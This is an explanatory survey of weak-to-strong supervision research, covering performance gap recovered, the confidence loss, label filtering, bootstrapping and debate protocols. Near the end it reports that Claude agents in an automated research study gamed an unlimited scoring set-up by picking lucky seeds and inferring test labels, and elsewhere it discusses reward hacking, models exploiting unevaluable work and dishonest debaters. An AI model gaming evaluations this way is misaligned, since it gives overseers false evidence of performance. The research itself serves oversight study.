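# Getting strong performance from weak supervision: debate, easy-to-hard generalization, small-model search and specialist-teacher routing compared

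## What it means to supervise a model stronger than its supervisor

In AI alignment research, weak supervision means training or checking an AI model (the strong model) with the help of a person or another model that is less capable at the task (the weak supervisor). Machine learning researchers also use the phrase more broadly, for any training on unreliable labels. Weak supervision matters because the standard ways of improving a model depend on someone who can tell its good output from its bad output.

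Someone reviewing code written by a model has to approve or reject a program that is too long and intricate to check line by line. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, describes an extreme case in which the program is a million lines long. Human reviewers would not be able to tell reliably whether such a program does what the user wanted, whether the model answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run.

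The reviewer still has options. In debate, a second model could attack the program while the first defends it, and the reviewer would rule on the dispute. In easy-to-hard generalization, the reviewer could train an automatic grader on small programs that people can check, then apply it to large ones. In weak-to-strong search, a small model that has learned the team's preferences scores the large model's code every few lines as it is written, and the search keeps only the best continuations. In co-supervised learning, specialists in security, databases and other areas would each label the examples in their own field, and the large model would learn from those labels.

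### Labels, rewards and checkers

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Each example pairs an input with a label, the output the model should learn to give. Researchers call a label "ground truth" when it is known to be correct.

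Many tasks have no single correct output. For these, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare the model's answers and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Since people cannot rate every answer, developers usually train a reward model on a sample of human judgements and use its scores in place of human ratings. An outcome reward model scores a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step.

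Training doesn't need a reward model when a program can check the answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists exact answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers, as well as hybrids that run the tests and then ask a learned judge about style or safety. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable by program whenever possible. A learned reward model only approximates what people want, and a model in training can exploit the approximation's errors, which is called reward hacking.

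Anyone with a reliable checker has little need for a weak supervisor. Yet experiments on weak supervision mostly use tasks with known answers, because researchers need those answers to tell whether the method worked. They withhold the correct labels from part of the procedure, then use them for scoring. Methods differ in exactly where they start using the labels again, and a claim of success depends on this choice.

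### Elicitation and teaching

A strong model trained on flawed labels could learn to reproduce the flaws. Burns and colleagues argue that it may do better, because a model that can generate complicated code, for example, should already have some internal basis for telling whether the code follows the user's instructions. The supervisor then only has to get the model to use an ability it already has (elicitation), rather than teach it the task. In their experiments, large models outperformed the small models that had labelled their training data, an effect they named weak-to-strong generalization.

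Other work supports the idea that pretrained models have abilities they do not show. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. So few parameters can store little new knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports matching or exceeding human supervision on a range of tasks without using any human labels.

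A rise in accuracy cannot by itself distinguish elicitation from teaching. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out, both can improve accuracy as data grows, and both can start from the same score, since a hidden ability and an absent one look alike until training begins. Their proposal is to measure how much information the model takes from the training data. For *n* training examples the excess description length (EDL) is

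$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on example *i* just before the model trains on it, which equals the number of bits needed to encode the label given the model's prediction. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average loss of the finished model on new examples. The sum is therefore the total extra loss during training compared with the finished model.

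Suppose two models start a yes-or-no task by guessing, at a loss of 1 bit per label, and both end at 0.1 bits. The first drops to 0.1 after five examples, each 0.9 bits above its final loss, so its EDL is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits. The second improves steadily over 2,000 examples, with an average excess of 0.45 bits, so its EDL is about 900 bits. Both reach the same final accuracy, but the first model's training looks like elicitation and the second's looks like teaching. Donoway and colleagues develop the measure through theorems and toy models. *Bits That Count* reports the expected pattern in language models, where a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large share of the model's maximum performance when training elicits an ability.

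The distinction is less settled for reinforcement learning. Some researchers argue that it only amplifies abilities the model already has, since a model that never produces a correct solution never earns a reward to learn from. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as still open, but cites a finding that starting the answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain for Qwen3. In contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues from theory and experiment that a model can master solvable sub-tasks and combine them into reasoning that the original model lacked. Some weak-supervision methods end with a round of reinforcement learning, and a gain from that round may come partly from existing abilities and partly from new ones.

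A weak supervisor can plausibly elicit an ability that it lacks but can hardly be expected to teach one, so the difference matters when judging a result. Burns and colleagues warn that current experiments may make elicitation artificially easy, because the pretraining text already contains human-level answers to human-level questions. Superhuman knowledge might be harder to elicit from a future model. The blogger sevdeawesome, in *A Review of Weak to Strong Generalization*, raises the same doubt about training on easy problems, which may only elicit what the model learned about hard problems in pretraining. That would still be useful to somebody who wants better answers from an existing model, but it would be weak evidence about problems that nobody has solved.

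### Stronger supervision or better generalization

Scalable oversight aims to strengthen the supervision until ordinary training works again, for instance by giving the supervisor AI assistance. Weak-to-strong generalization leaves the supervision weak and aims to make the strong model learn the intended task instead of the supervisor's mistakes. In the LessWrong post *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, Ansh treats the two as independent routes to the same goal and urges researchers to mix them freely.

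Scalable oversight and generalization rest on different assumptions. Scalable oversight methods usually exploit some structure in the problem, such as being able to split it into parts or evaluate an answer more easily than produce one. For example, a reviewer who could not have written a program may still be able to confirm that a particular input makes it crash. Generalization does not need that structure. Jan Leike, a co-author of the OpenAI study, suggests in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that it could be used where evaluation is no easier than generation. This requires what Leike calls a "leap of faith", because nobody can confirm that the model generalized as intended on tasks that nobody can evaluate. Leike adds that a very capable model might recognize when its work cannot be evaluated and exploit that.

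These methods can also be combined. In one of Leike's examples, people judge a set of debates, and a strong model then learns from their verdicts how to judge new ones. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) uses a strong model to improve a weak model's supervision, then trains the strong model on the improved supervision.

Debate belongs to scalable oversight. Easy-to-hard generalization relies on generalizing from easy problems to hard ones, rather than from wrong labels to right ones. Co-supervised learning combines oversight and generalization, since choosing a suitable teacher improves the labels but the student must still do better than them. Weak-to-strong search is harder to classify. Its inventors count it as weak-to-strong generalization, but the strong model learns nothing and is guided only while it generates text.

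The approaches are hard to compare in practice, partly because they allow different capability gaps between supervisor and model. Ansh notes that a weak model must be able to follow instructions to take part in scalable oversight, which rules out very weak models. The OpenAI study could pair GPT-4 with a labeller at the level of GPT-2, even though that labeller was far too limited to follow an argument.

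### Four meanings of "weak"

Whether a supervisor counts as weak depends on the supervisor's job. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) argues that a supervisor who cannot solve or judge a whole task may still write useful criticism of an answer. The four methods use verdicts, labels or scores, and the supervision in each falls short in a different way.

In debate, the weak supervisor is a judge who could not reliably answer the question alone. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) let the debaters read the story that a question was about but hid it from the judge, who was otherwise as capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) showed the judge everything but used a less able model as the judge. In one pairing, the debating model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% of a set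 of abstract puzzles unaided, while the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. A judge who can't see the text needs someone to quote it, but a less able one needs an argument simple enough to check.

Neither team fine-tuned any models; they only prompted the debaters and the model judges. Both teams used the correct answers to score the verdicts, and Khan and colleagues also used them to pick the two options for the debaters to defend. "Debate" can also mean that several models discuss a question and take a majority vote. Elasky and colleagues distinguish that technique from debate before a judge, and results for one are weak evidence about the other.

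In easy-to-hard generalization, supervision is weak because the labels cover only easy problems. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, assume that people label easy problems well and hard problems not at all. They used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. The grader can be larger than the model whose solutions it grades. In one combination, the grader had 34 billion parameters and the model writing the solutions had 7 billion.

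The researchers train both the solution writer and the grader, a reward model, on the easy problems. They then freeze the grader and use it to score solutions to the hard problems. They either freeze the solution writer too or train it further on those scores. The correct labels for the easy problems are worked solutions, final answers and marks for individual steps. The researchers use correct labels for the hard problems only to measure accuracy.

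Sun and colleagues call this method "easy-to-hard". Some summaries call it "easy-to-strong", but the first name is better because the difficulty of the problems changes between training and use. Burns and colleagues had already used "easy-to-hard" for data in which a weak supervisor labels the easy examples reliably and leaves the hard ones unlabelled. Hase and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, use it for models that learn to answer easy questions and are then given hard ones directly, without a separate grader. A result described as easy-to-hard may therefore concern a model that grades answers or one that writes them.

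Weak-to-strong search uses "weak" most literally, to mean a small model with modest abilities. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) steers a large model with two versions of a small one, from before and after training on preference data. It scores a piece of text by taking the log probability that the tuned version assigns to it and subtracting the log probability that the untuned version assigns. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, the small models reused in the paper won about 10% of comparisons against GPT-4-Turbo, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct, one of the large models being steered, won 34.4% without steering.

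The large model stays frozen, and only the small one is trained, using preference labels. Each label records which of two answers a rater liked better, so there may be no correct answer anywhere in the process.

In co-supervised learning, each teacher is competent in one area. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, divided the 1,000 categories of the image collection ImageNet among up to eight teachers, so that with eight, each covered 125 categories. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from a similar case, in which no single human expert can verify an entire answer.

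Liu and Alahi trained the teachers first and then kept them fixed. They trained only the student's final classification layer, on top of a frozen image encoder. They chose the teacher for each image based on how closely its output matched the student's current prediction. They used correct labels to train the teachers and in the final test, but not to make this choice.

Here, "routing" means this choice among teachers. The word is more familiar from mixture-of-experts networks, in which a router sends each input to a few of the many expert sub-networks inside a single model. Liu and Alahi's method borrows from that tradition, and their paper's subtitle mentions a "Hierarchical Mixture of Experts". But the experts inside a network train jointly with their router, and the router learns from correct labels, which are missing when the supervisor is weak. The specialist teachers are separate models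 that are already trained, and the student runs without them once it has learned from them.

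## Measuring the baseline: training a strong model directly on weak labels

The simplest way to use a weak supervisor is to have it label a set of examples, then fine-tune the strong model on those labels as if they were correct. Every other method takes more work, so it is only worth running if it beats this baseline. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues described how to measure the baseline, and most later studies of weak labels follow their procedure.

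### Three training runs and one ratio

The measurement needs a task with known answers, a small pretrained model and a large one.

1. Train the weak supervisor. Fine-tune the small model on correct labels for half of the training data, then use it to label the other half. Its accuracy on a separate test set is the weak performance.
2. Train the strong student. Fine-tune the large model on the weak supervisor's labels and measure its accuracy on the same test set.
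3. Train the strong ceiling. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels and measure its accuracy too.

The supervisor must not label examples that it trained on, because its labels for them would be unrealistically good. Burns and colleagues also keep related questions, such as several about one passage, in the same half of the data. On yes-or-no tasks each weak label is a probability, such as a 0.7 chance of "yes", and the student learns to match it.

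The three accuracies give the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 15/20, or 75%. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it is worse. A PGR above 100% means the student beat the model trained on correct labels, so the "ceiling" was not the strong model's real limit.

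PGR is unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 78% and the ceiling is 80%, a one-point change in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 50 points. A higher PGR also doesn't always mean a better model. In a side experiment on images, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two newer models. One student reached 60.7% accuracy and the other 64.2%, but the less accurate student had the higher PGR (57.8% against 41.5%) because its ceiling was lower (63.7% against 74.9%).

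### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, meaning models that had been through pretraining only. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on three kinds of task:

- 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The team turned each into balanced yes-or-no questions, so that guessing scores 50%.
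- Chess puzzles, in which the model has to name the best first move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student.
- Reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two responses a human labeller preferred. The comparisons came from the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but the margins varied widely. These results remain the usual point of reference, although far stronger models now exist.

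On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. This figure is rough, since Burns and colleagues also report a median PGR of about 25% for their smallest supervisor and largest student. PGR rose with both supervisor size and student size.

In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, though it could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. Some students played worse than they had before fine-tuning. PGR can't be used to detect this decline because it measures improvement over the supervisor's score, not over the strong model's original score, so the strong model also needs to be tested before fine-tuning.

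Reward modelling gave the worst results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller. Since RLHF depends on reward models, Burns and colleagues concluded that it would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without new techniques. Training the student first on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels, partly remedied this, raising PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. Some of that gain may have come from outside the weak supervision, because people or stronger models could have written some of the responses.

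Another way to pass on weak labels is to put a few weakly labelled examples in the student's prompt, which takes little effort and leaves its parameters unchanged. When Burns and colleagues tried this on seven language tasks, it worked poorly with small students but matched or beat plain fine-tuning with the largest.

The basic effect also appears in openly available models. The research group EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement.

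### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

A student trained on weak labels can get worse even if it never sees the same example twice, because it can learn the patterns in its supervisor's errors. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples. For example, if the supervisor too often marks long answers as correct, the student can predict the supervisor's labels better by learning to favour long answers. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the student would copy its supervisor exactly and PGR would be zero.

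Burns and colleagues found that their student models agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so the students had learned some of its mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell well before the student had finished one pass through the training data.

Stopping training when the student's performance peaks would reduce overfitting, but finding the peak takes correct labels, which somebody who depends on a weak supervisor doesn't have for the task. Burns and colleagues call using correct labels this way "cheating" and did it only to measure how much overfitting lowered performance. Compared with training to the end, stopping at the peak raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling and by 15 points on the language tasks. On the language tasks, PGR was also 10 points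 higher than with a legitimate alternative, which stops training when the student best matches a held-out set of weak labels.

In the worked example above, 15 points of PGR equal 3 points of accuracy, so a student reported at 75% might have reached only 72% without the use of the test's correct answers. The same objection applies to a learning rate, random seed or filtering threshold chosen using those answers.

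More weak labels do not necessarily help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model in which, under some conditions, the student beats its supervisor only if the number of weak labels falls within a certain range. Under other conditions, a large enough student keeps improving with more labels. The paper also points to large experiments on language models in which adding weak labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage over its supervisor.

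In preliminary trials at OpenAI, Burns and colleagues found that standard defences against overfitting gave no significant improvement, although they did not tune them thoroughly. They tried stronger weight decay, dropout, averaging the model's parameters over training, updating only a restricted part of each layer, and a loss function designed for noisy labels.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

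The most successful of OpenAI's remedies on language tasks rewards the student for trusting its own judgement. Burns and colleagues add a second term to the usual training loss:

$$L_{\text{conf}}(f) = (1-\alpha)\cdot \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a question, $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer is "yes", and $f_w(x)$ is the weak label. CE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty for predictions that differ from a target. The first term pulls the student towards the weak label, as in plain training.

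The target in the second term, $\hat f_t(x)$, is the student's own prediction rounded to 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. This term makes the student more confident in its own predictions. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the weak label is 0.4, a low-confidence "no", and the student predicts 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the student's prediction rounds to 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the combined target is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. Training on the weak label alone would pull the student towards "no", but the combined target lets it keep its "yes". If "yes" is wrong, including the student's rounded answer in the target reinforces the error.

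Burns and colleagues guard against this in two ways. They raise $\alpha$ gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student learns something about the task before the loss gives much weight to its own answers. The final value is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. They also reset the threshold for each batch so that exactly half of the answers round to "yes", which matches the balanced datasets. That adjustment is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, so the loss can't be applied directly to writing code or prose.

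With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students trained with it copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the advantage of using correct labels rather than weak ones to choose when to stop training shrank from 15 points to about 5. But smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with plain training.

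Later tests on smaller models have found weaker and less consistent effects. EleutherAI found that the confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average difference was not statistically significant. The group notes that OpenAI's curves also show little benefit for models of about this size. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement with GPT-2 models.

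Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the loss with a larger student, Qwen-14B, and two supervisors. Their datasets cover science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and commonsense reading (CosmosQA).

| Supervisor | Dataset | PGR, plain training | PGR, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 4% | −11% |
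| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21% | 27% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 45% | 59% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21% | 21% |

GPT-2 was about equally accurate on SciQ and BoolQ, at roughly 65%, so label quality alone can't explain why the loss helped on one and hurt on the other. After plain training, however, the SciQ student reached 78% accuracy and the BoolQ student only 66%. The loss reinforces the student's own predictions, so it probably helps only when those predictions are already fairly good. That is hard to check in advance without correct labels.

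### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Bootstrapping can cross a large gap between supervisor and student in several steps. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which trains on those labels and then labels new data for a still larger model. Burns and colleagues tried this with two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student, and used 50,000 new puzzles for each step of the chess version.

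In chess, bootstrapping improved PGR, most of all for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off with direct training. Bootstrapping produced small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling.

The baseline results suggest why. In chess, students recovered much of the gap when it was small but little when it was large, so several small steps should work better than one big step. On the other tasks, PGR did not fall as the gap widened, so there was little reason to split the gap into steps. A team can therefore test a few pairs of models first and bootstrap only if PGR drops sharply as the gap widens.

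### Filtering the labels without losing the hard questions

Removing labels that are likely to be wrong has had mixed results. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, but not when accuracy reached 70% to 80%. EleutherAI removed the 10% of labels that disagreed most with a simple classifier built on the strong model's internal activations, and got worse results than with plain training.

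A filter also changes which questions the student sees. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, studied this with mathematics problems. They sampled ten worked solutions per problem from the weak model and treated the share that agreed on the most common answer as its confidence. Stricter thresholds gave more accurate labels but also removed the problems the weak model found difficult. Average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Past a certain threshold, the student got worse even though its labels were still becoming more accurate.

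Their solution puts some of the hard problems back:

1. Keep the problems on which the weak model is confident, and train the strong model on its solutions.
2. Use this trained model to solve the discarded problems, again with ten attempts each.
3. Keep the new solutions on which it is confident, and add them to the first set.
4. Train a fresh copy of the strong model on the combined set.

The second filter is necessary. When Shi and colleagues added all the new solutions without checking confidence, accuracy stayed level or fell.

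Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The weak model scored 74.8%, and the ceiling was 80.4%. Plain training on weak labels reached 75.2% accuracy, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 7%. The first filter produced most of the improvement, raising accuracy to 80.3% (PGR 99%), and restoring hard problems raised it to 81.5% (PGR 121%).

The figures above 100% need some caution because the gap here is under 6 points and the quoted results are the best among several thresholds that the team compared on the test problems themselves. In the team's check on another benchmark, MATH, the best configuration for a DeepSeek student had a PGR of 127% on the usual 500 test problems but 107% on a set of 5,000, which gives an idea of the uncertainty.

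Shi and colleagues also found that the student needs the weak model's reasoning in its training labels. When the GSM8K labels contained only final answers, the student scored 13.6%, below the weak model's 14.6%. A worked solution with a wrong answer may still contain several correct steps that the student can learn from.

Lang and colleagues replace some labels instead of discarding questions. They train a classifier to predict whether the strong model can already answer a question correctly. If it probably can, they use the strong model's answer as the label. Otherwise they use the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as supervisor, PGR reached 65% on SciQ, 15% on BoolQ and 35% on CosmosQA, better than either method in the table above. Training the classifier requires questions with correct labels, but these can come from a different dataset.

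### Results from 2026

Filters have since improved. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict whether the weak model's answer is correct, using the model's internal activations as it finishes the answer. The student is then trained only on the labels with the highest predicted reliability. Like the classifier of Lang and colleagues, the network needs some correct labels to learn from. These came from other datasets for question answering and mathematics, and from a separate part of the same puzzle collection for chess.

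The table shows accuracy in percent. "Plain" means training on a random selection of weak labels, and "correct" means training on the same number of correct ones.

| Task | Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Untrained student | Plain | Filtered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Question answering | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
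| Mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B → 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Plain training now looks stronger in some cases than it did in 2023. It closed most of the gap between the Qwen3 students and the correct-label result in question answering and mathematics. In question answering, however, it improved the OLMo2 student by less than one point, and nearly all of that student's gain came from the filter.

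Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's score, whereas PGR measures it from the supervisor's score. For the Qwen3 student in question answering, plain training recovers 87% on their measure, which corresponds to a PGR of 97%. The student would have had a PGR of 78% before any training. When a strong model already does well before training, a high PGR provides little information about the weak labels.

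The ceiling can also be misleading, as the last row shows. The student trained on the filtered set beat the one trained on correct labels by about four points. Uzunoğlu and colleagues then replaced the remaining wrong labels in the filtered set with the dataset's correct moves, and accuracy barely changed, from 44.1% to 43.6%. So the advantage came mostly from which puzzles the filter had chosen, and the ceiling was too low because its puzzles had been selected at random.

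The filter favoured easier puzzles, which seems to conflict with the finding of Shi and colleagues that students need hard ones. To separate the effect of easier puzzles from that of cleaner labels, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students on puzzles of the same difficulty as the filtered set but without the cleaner labels. The easier mix helped the two smaller students but lowered the 14B student's accuracy from 38.1% to 35.9%, so for the strongest student the cleaner labels had to make up for the loss from easier puzzles.

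They also retried bootstrapping in chess, from the 0.6B model up to the 14B one. Going through intermediate models gave 39.1% instead of 38.1% with unfiltered labels, and 48.2% instead of 44.1% with filtering at each step.

The student models for mathematics were trained with reinforcement learning, which has a different problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) finds that success with noisy or makeshift rewards depends largely on what the model learned beforehand. Some models quickly reach a high training reward by giving correct answers that their written reasoning does not support, and these models generalize poorly. If the reward has levelled off and test performance is flat, more reinforcement learning is unlikely to help. Fine-tuning on explicit reasoning before reinforcement learning starts is a better use of the computation.

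Human preferences are still difficult to learn from weak labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base in judging which of two chat responses was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including training on all the weak labels and training on only the confident ones. Their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 23%, close to OpenAI's results on reward modelling.

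They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which spent a combined 800 hours proposing methods and running experiments, at a cost of about $18,000. The best method reached a PGR of 97%. One of the simpler methods, which reached 68%, first trains the student on the half of the data with the most confident labels, then continues on all of the data at a lower learning rate. This way, the student starts with cleaner labels but still trains on the hard examples.

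The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that happened to score best, or by changing one answer at a time and inferring the correct label from the change in PGR. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring lets a method adapt to the test data even without deliberate gaming.

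Results on other tasks are therefore better evidence. With only its settings adjusted, the best method had a PGR of 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second-best method reached 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method uses the strong model's own preferences to estimate which weak labels are wrong, and it had reached a PGR of 78% on the small models. On Sonnet 4 it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers attribute this to how they asked for the model's preferences, which produced a signal too weak to correct the labels.

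## Using a debate to help a weak judge decide whether an answer is right

Filters and modified training losses limit the harm that a weak supervisor's mistakes do to the student, but they don't prevent the mistakes. Debate is meant to prevent some of them by having the supervisor read strong models' arguments before giving a verdict.

### Why arguing might help

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements to convince a human judge. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

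"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because each debater has a reason to raise the strongest objection to the other's last statement. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, Bob wins, because she hasn't refuted the case for Bali.

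Narrowing a dispute this way can settle questions that are too large to check directly. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and how many are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 40 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

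Irving and colleagues turn this into a theorem, which assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs. Under these assumptions, a judge limited to polynomial time (running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who sees only one model's answer and supporting evidence can settle problems in NP, which is widely believed to be a much smaller class.

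"AI safety via debate" also includes a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debaters competed to choose the pixels, and they could pick misleading ones but could not fake them. With debate, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### Obfuscated arguments and prover-estimator debate

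In the prime number example, Bob can always tell which half is wrong, but a real debater may know that an argument contains a mistake without being able to find it. A dishonest opponent can exploit this by splitting an easy question into subclaims that are too hard for anyone to check. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in early experiments.

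Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks the supporting argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says that it is too high or too low.
4. The two debate that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that the judge can check.

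The estimator no longer has to locate the mistake. If a program has a bug that neither debater can find, the estimator can give low probabilities to the claims that the program works, and the prover cannot show that any one of them is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover using a comparable amount of computation.

An honest prover can win too, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. If an argument needs 50 independent subclaims to all be true, and each has a probability of 99.5%, the whole argument holds with a probability of 78%. At 98% each, that falls to 36%. An estimator could therefore defeat the argument with doubts too small for the prover to refute. To prevent this, the prover needs redundancy, such as several tests that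 cover the same piece of code. If every practical argument for a correct answer is unstable, the protocol rejects the answer.

An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the authors found and corrected the error. The theorem concerns what good strategies can achieve, but training might not find those strategies. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to debate theory in general and prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more errors in what a model learns.

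### Running a debate and choosing a baseline

The procedure of Khan and colleagues is typical of experiments on judging debates:

1. Take a question with two possible answers, one of them correct.
2. Assign one answer to each of two copies of the same model.
3. Run three rounds. In each, both debaters write up to 150 words at the same time, having read only the earlier rounds. They can reason in private first.
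4. Show the judge the transcript and ask for a verdict.
5. If the judge is a model, ask again with the debaters' order swapped, because model judges tend to favour one position.

The score is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Khan and colleagues compare this score with the judge's score under consultancy to find out what the opponent contributes. In consultancy, one model argues for an assigned answer over the same number of rounds, and the judge can ask it questions. The consultant gets 300 words per round, so the judge reads as much argument as in a debate, from the same model with the same information. They run two consultancies for each question, one for the correct answer and one for the wrong answer.

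*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. But a chatbot normally argues for the answer it prefers, so later studies added open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. The meaning of a lead for debate therefore depends on which baseline was used.

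| Baseline | What the judge gets | What a lead for debate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The question and any answer options | The arguments helped at all |
| Assigned consultancy | One side's case, for a wrong answer half the time | An opponent helped against a model told to mislead |
| Open consultancy | One side's case, for the answer the model chose | An opponent helped against the model's own mistakes |
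| Answer only | A proposed answer without any argument | The debate added something to the judge's own checking |

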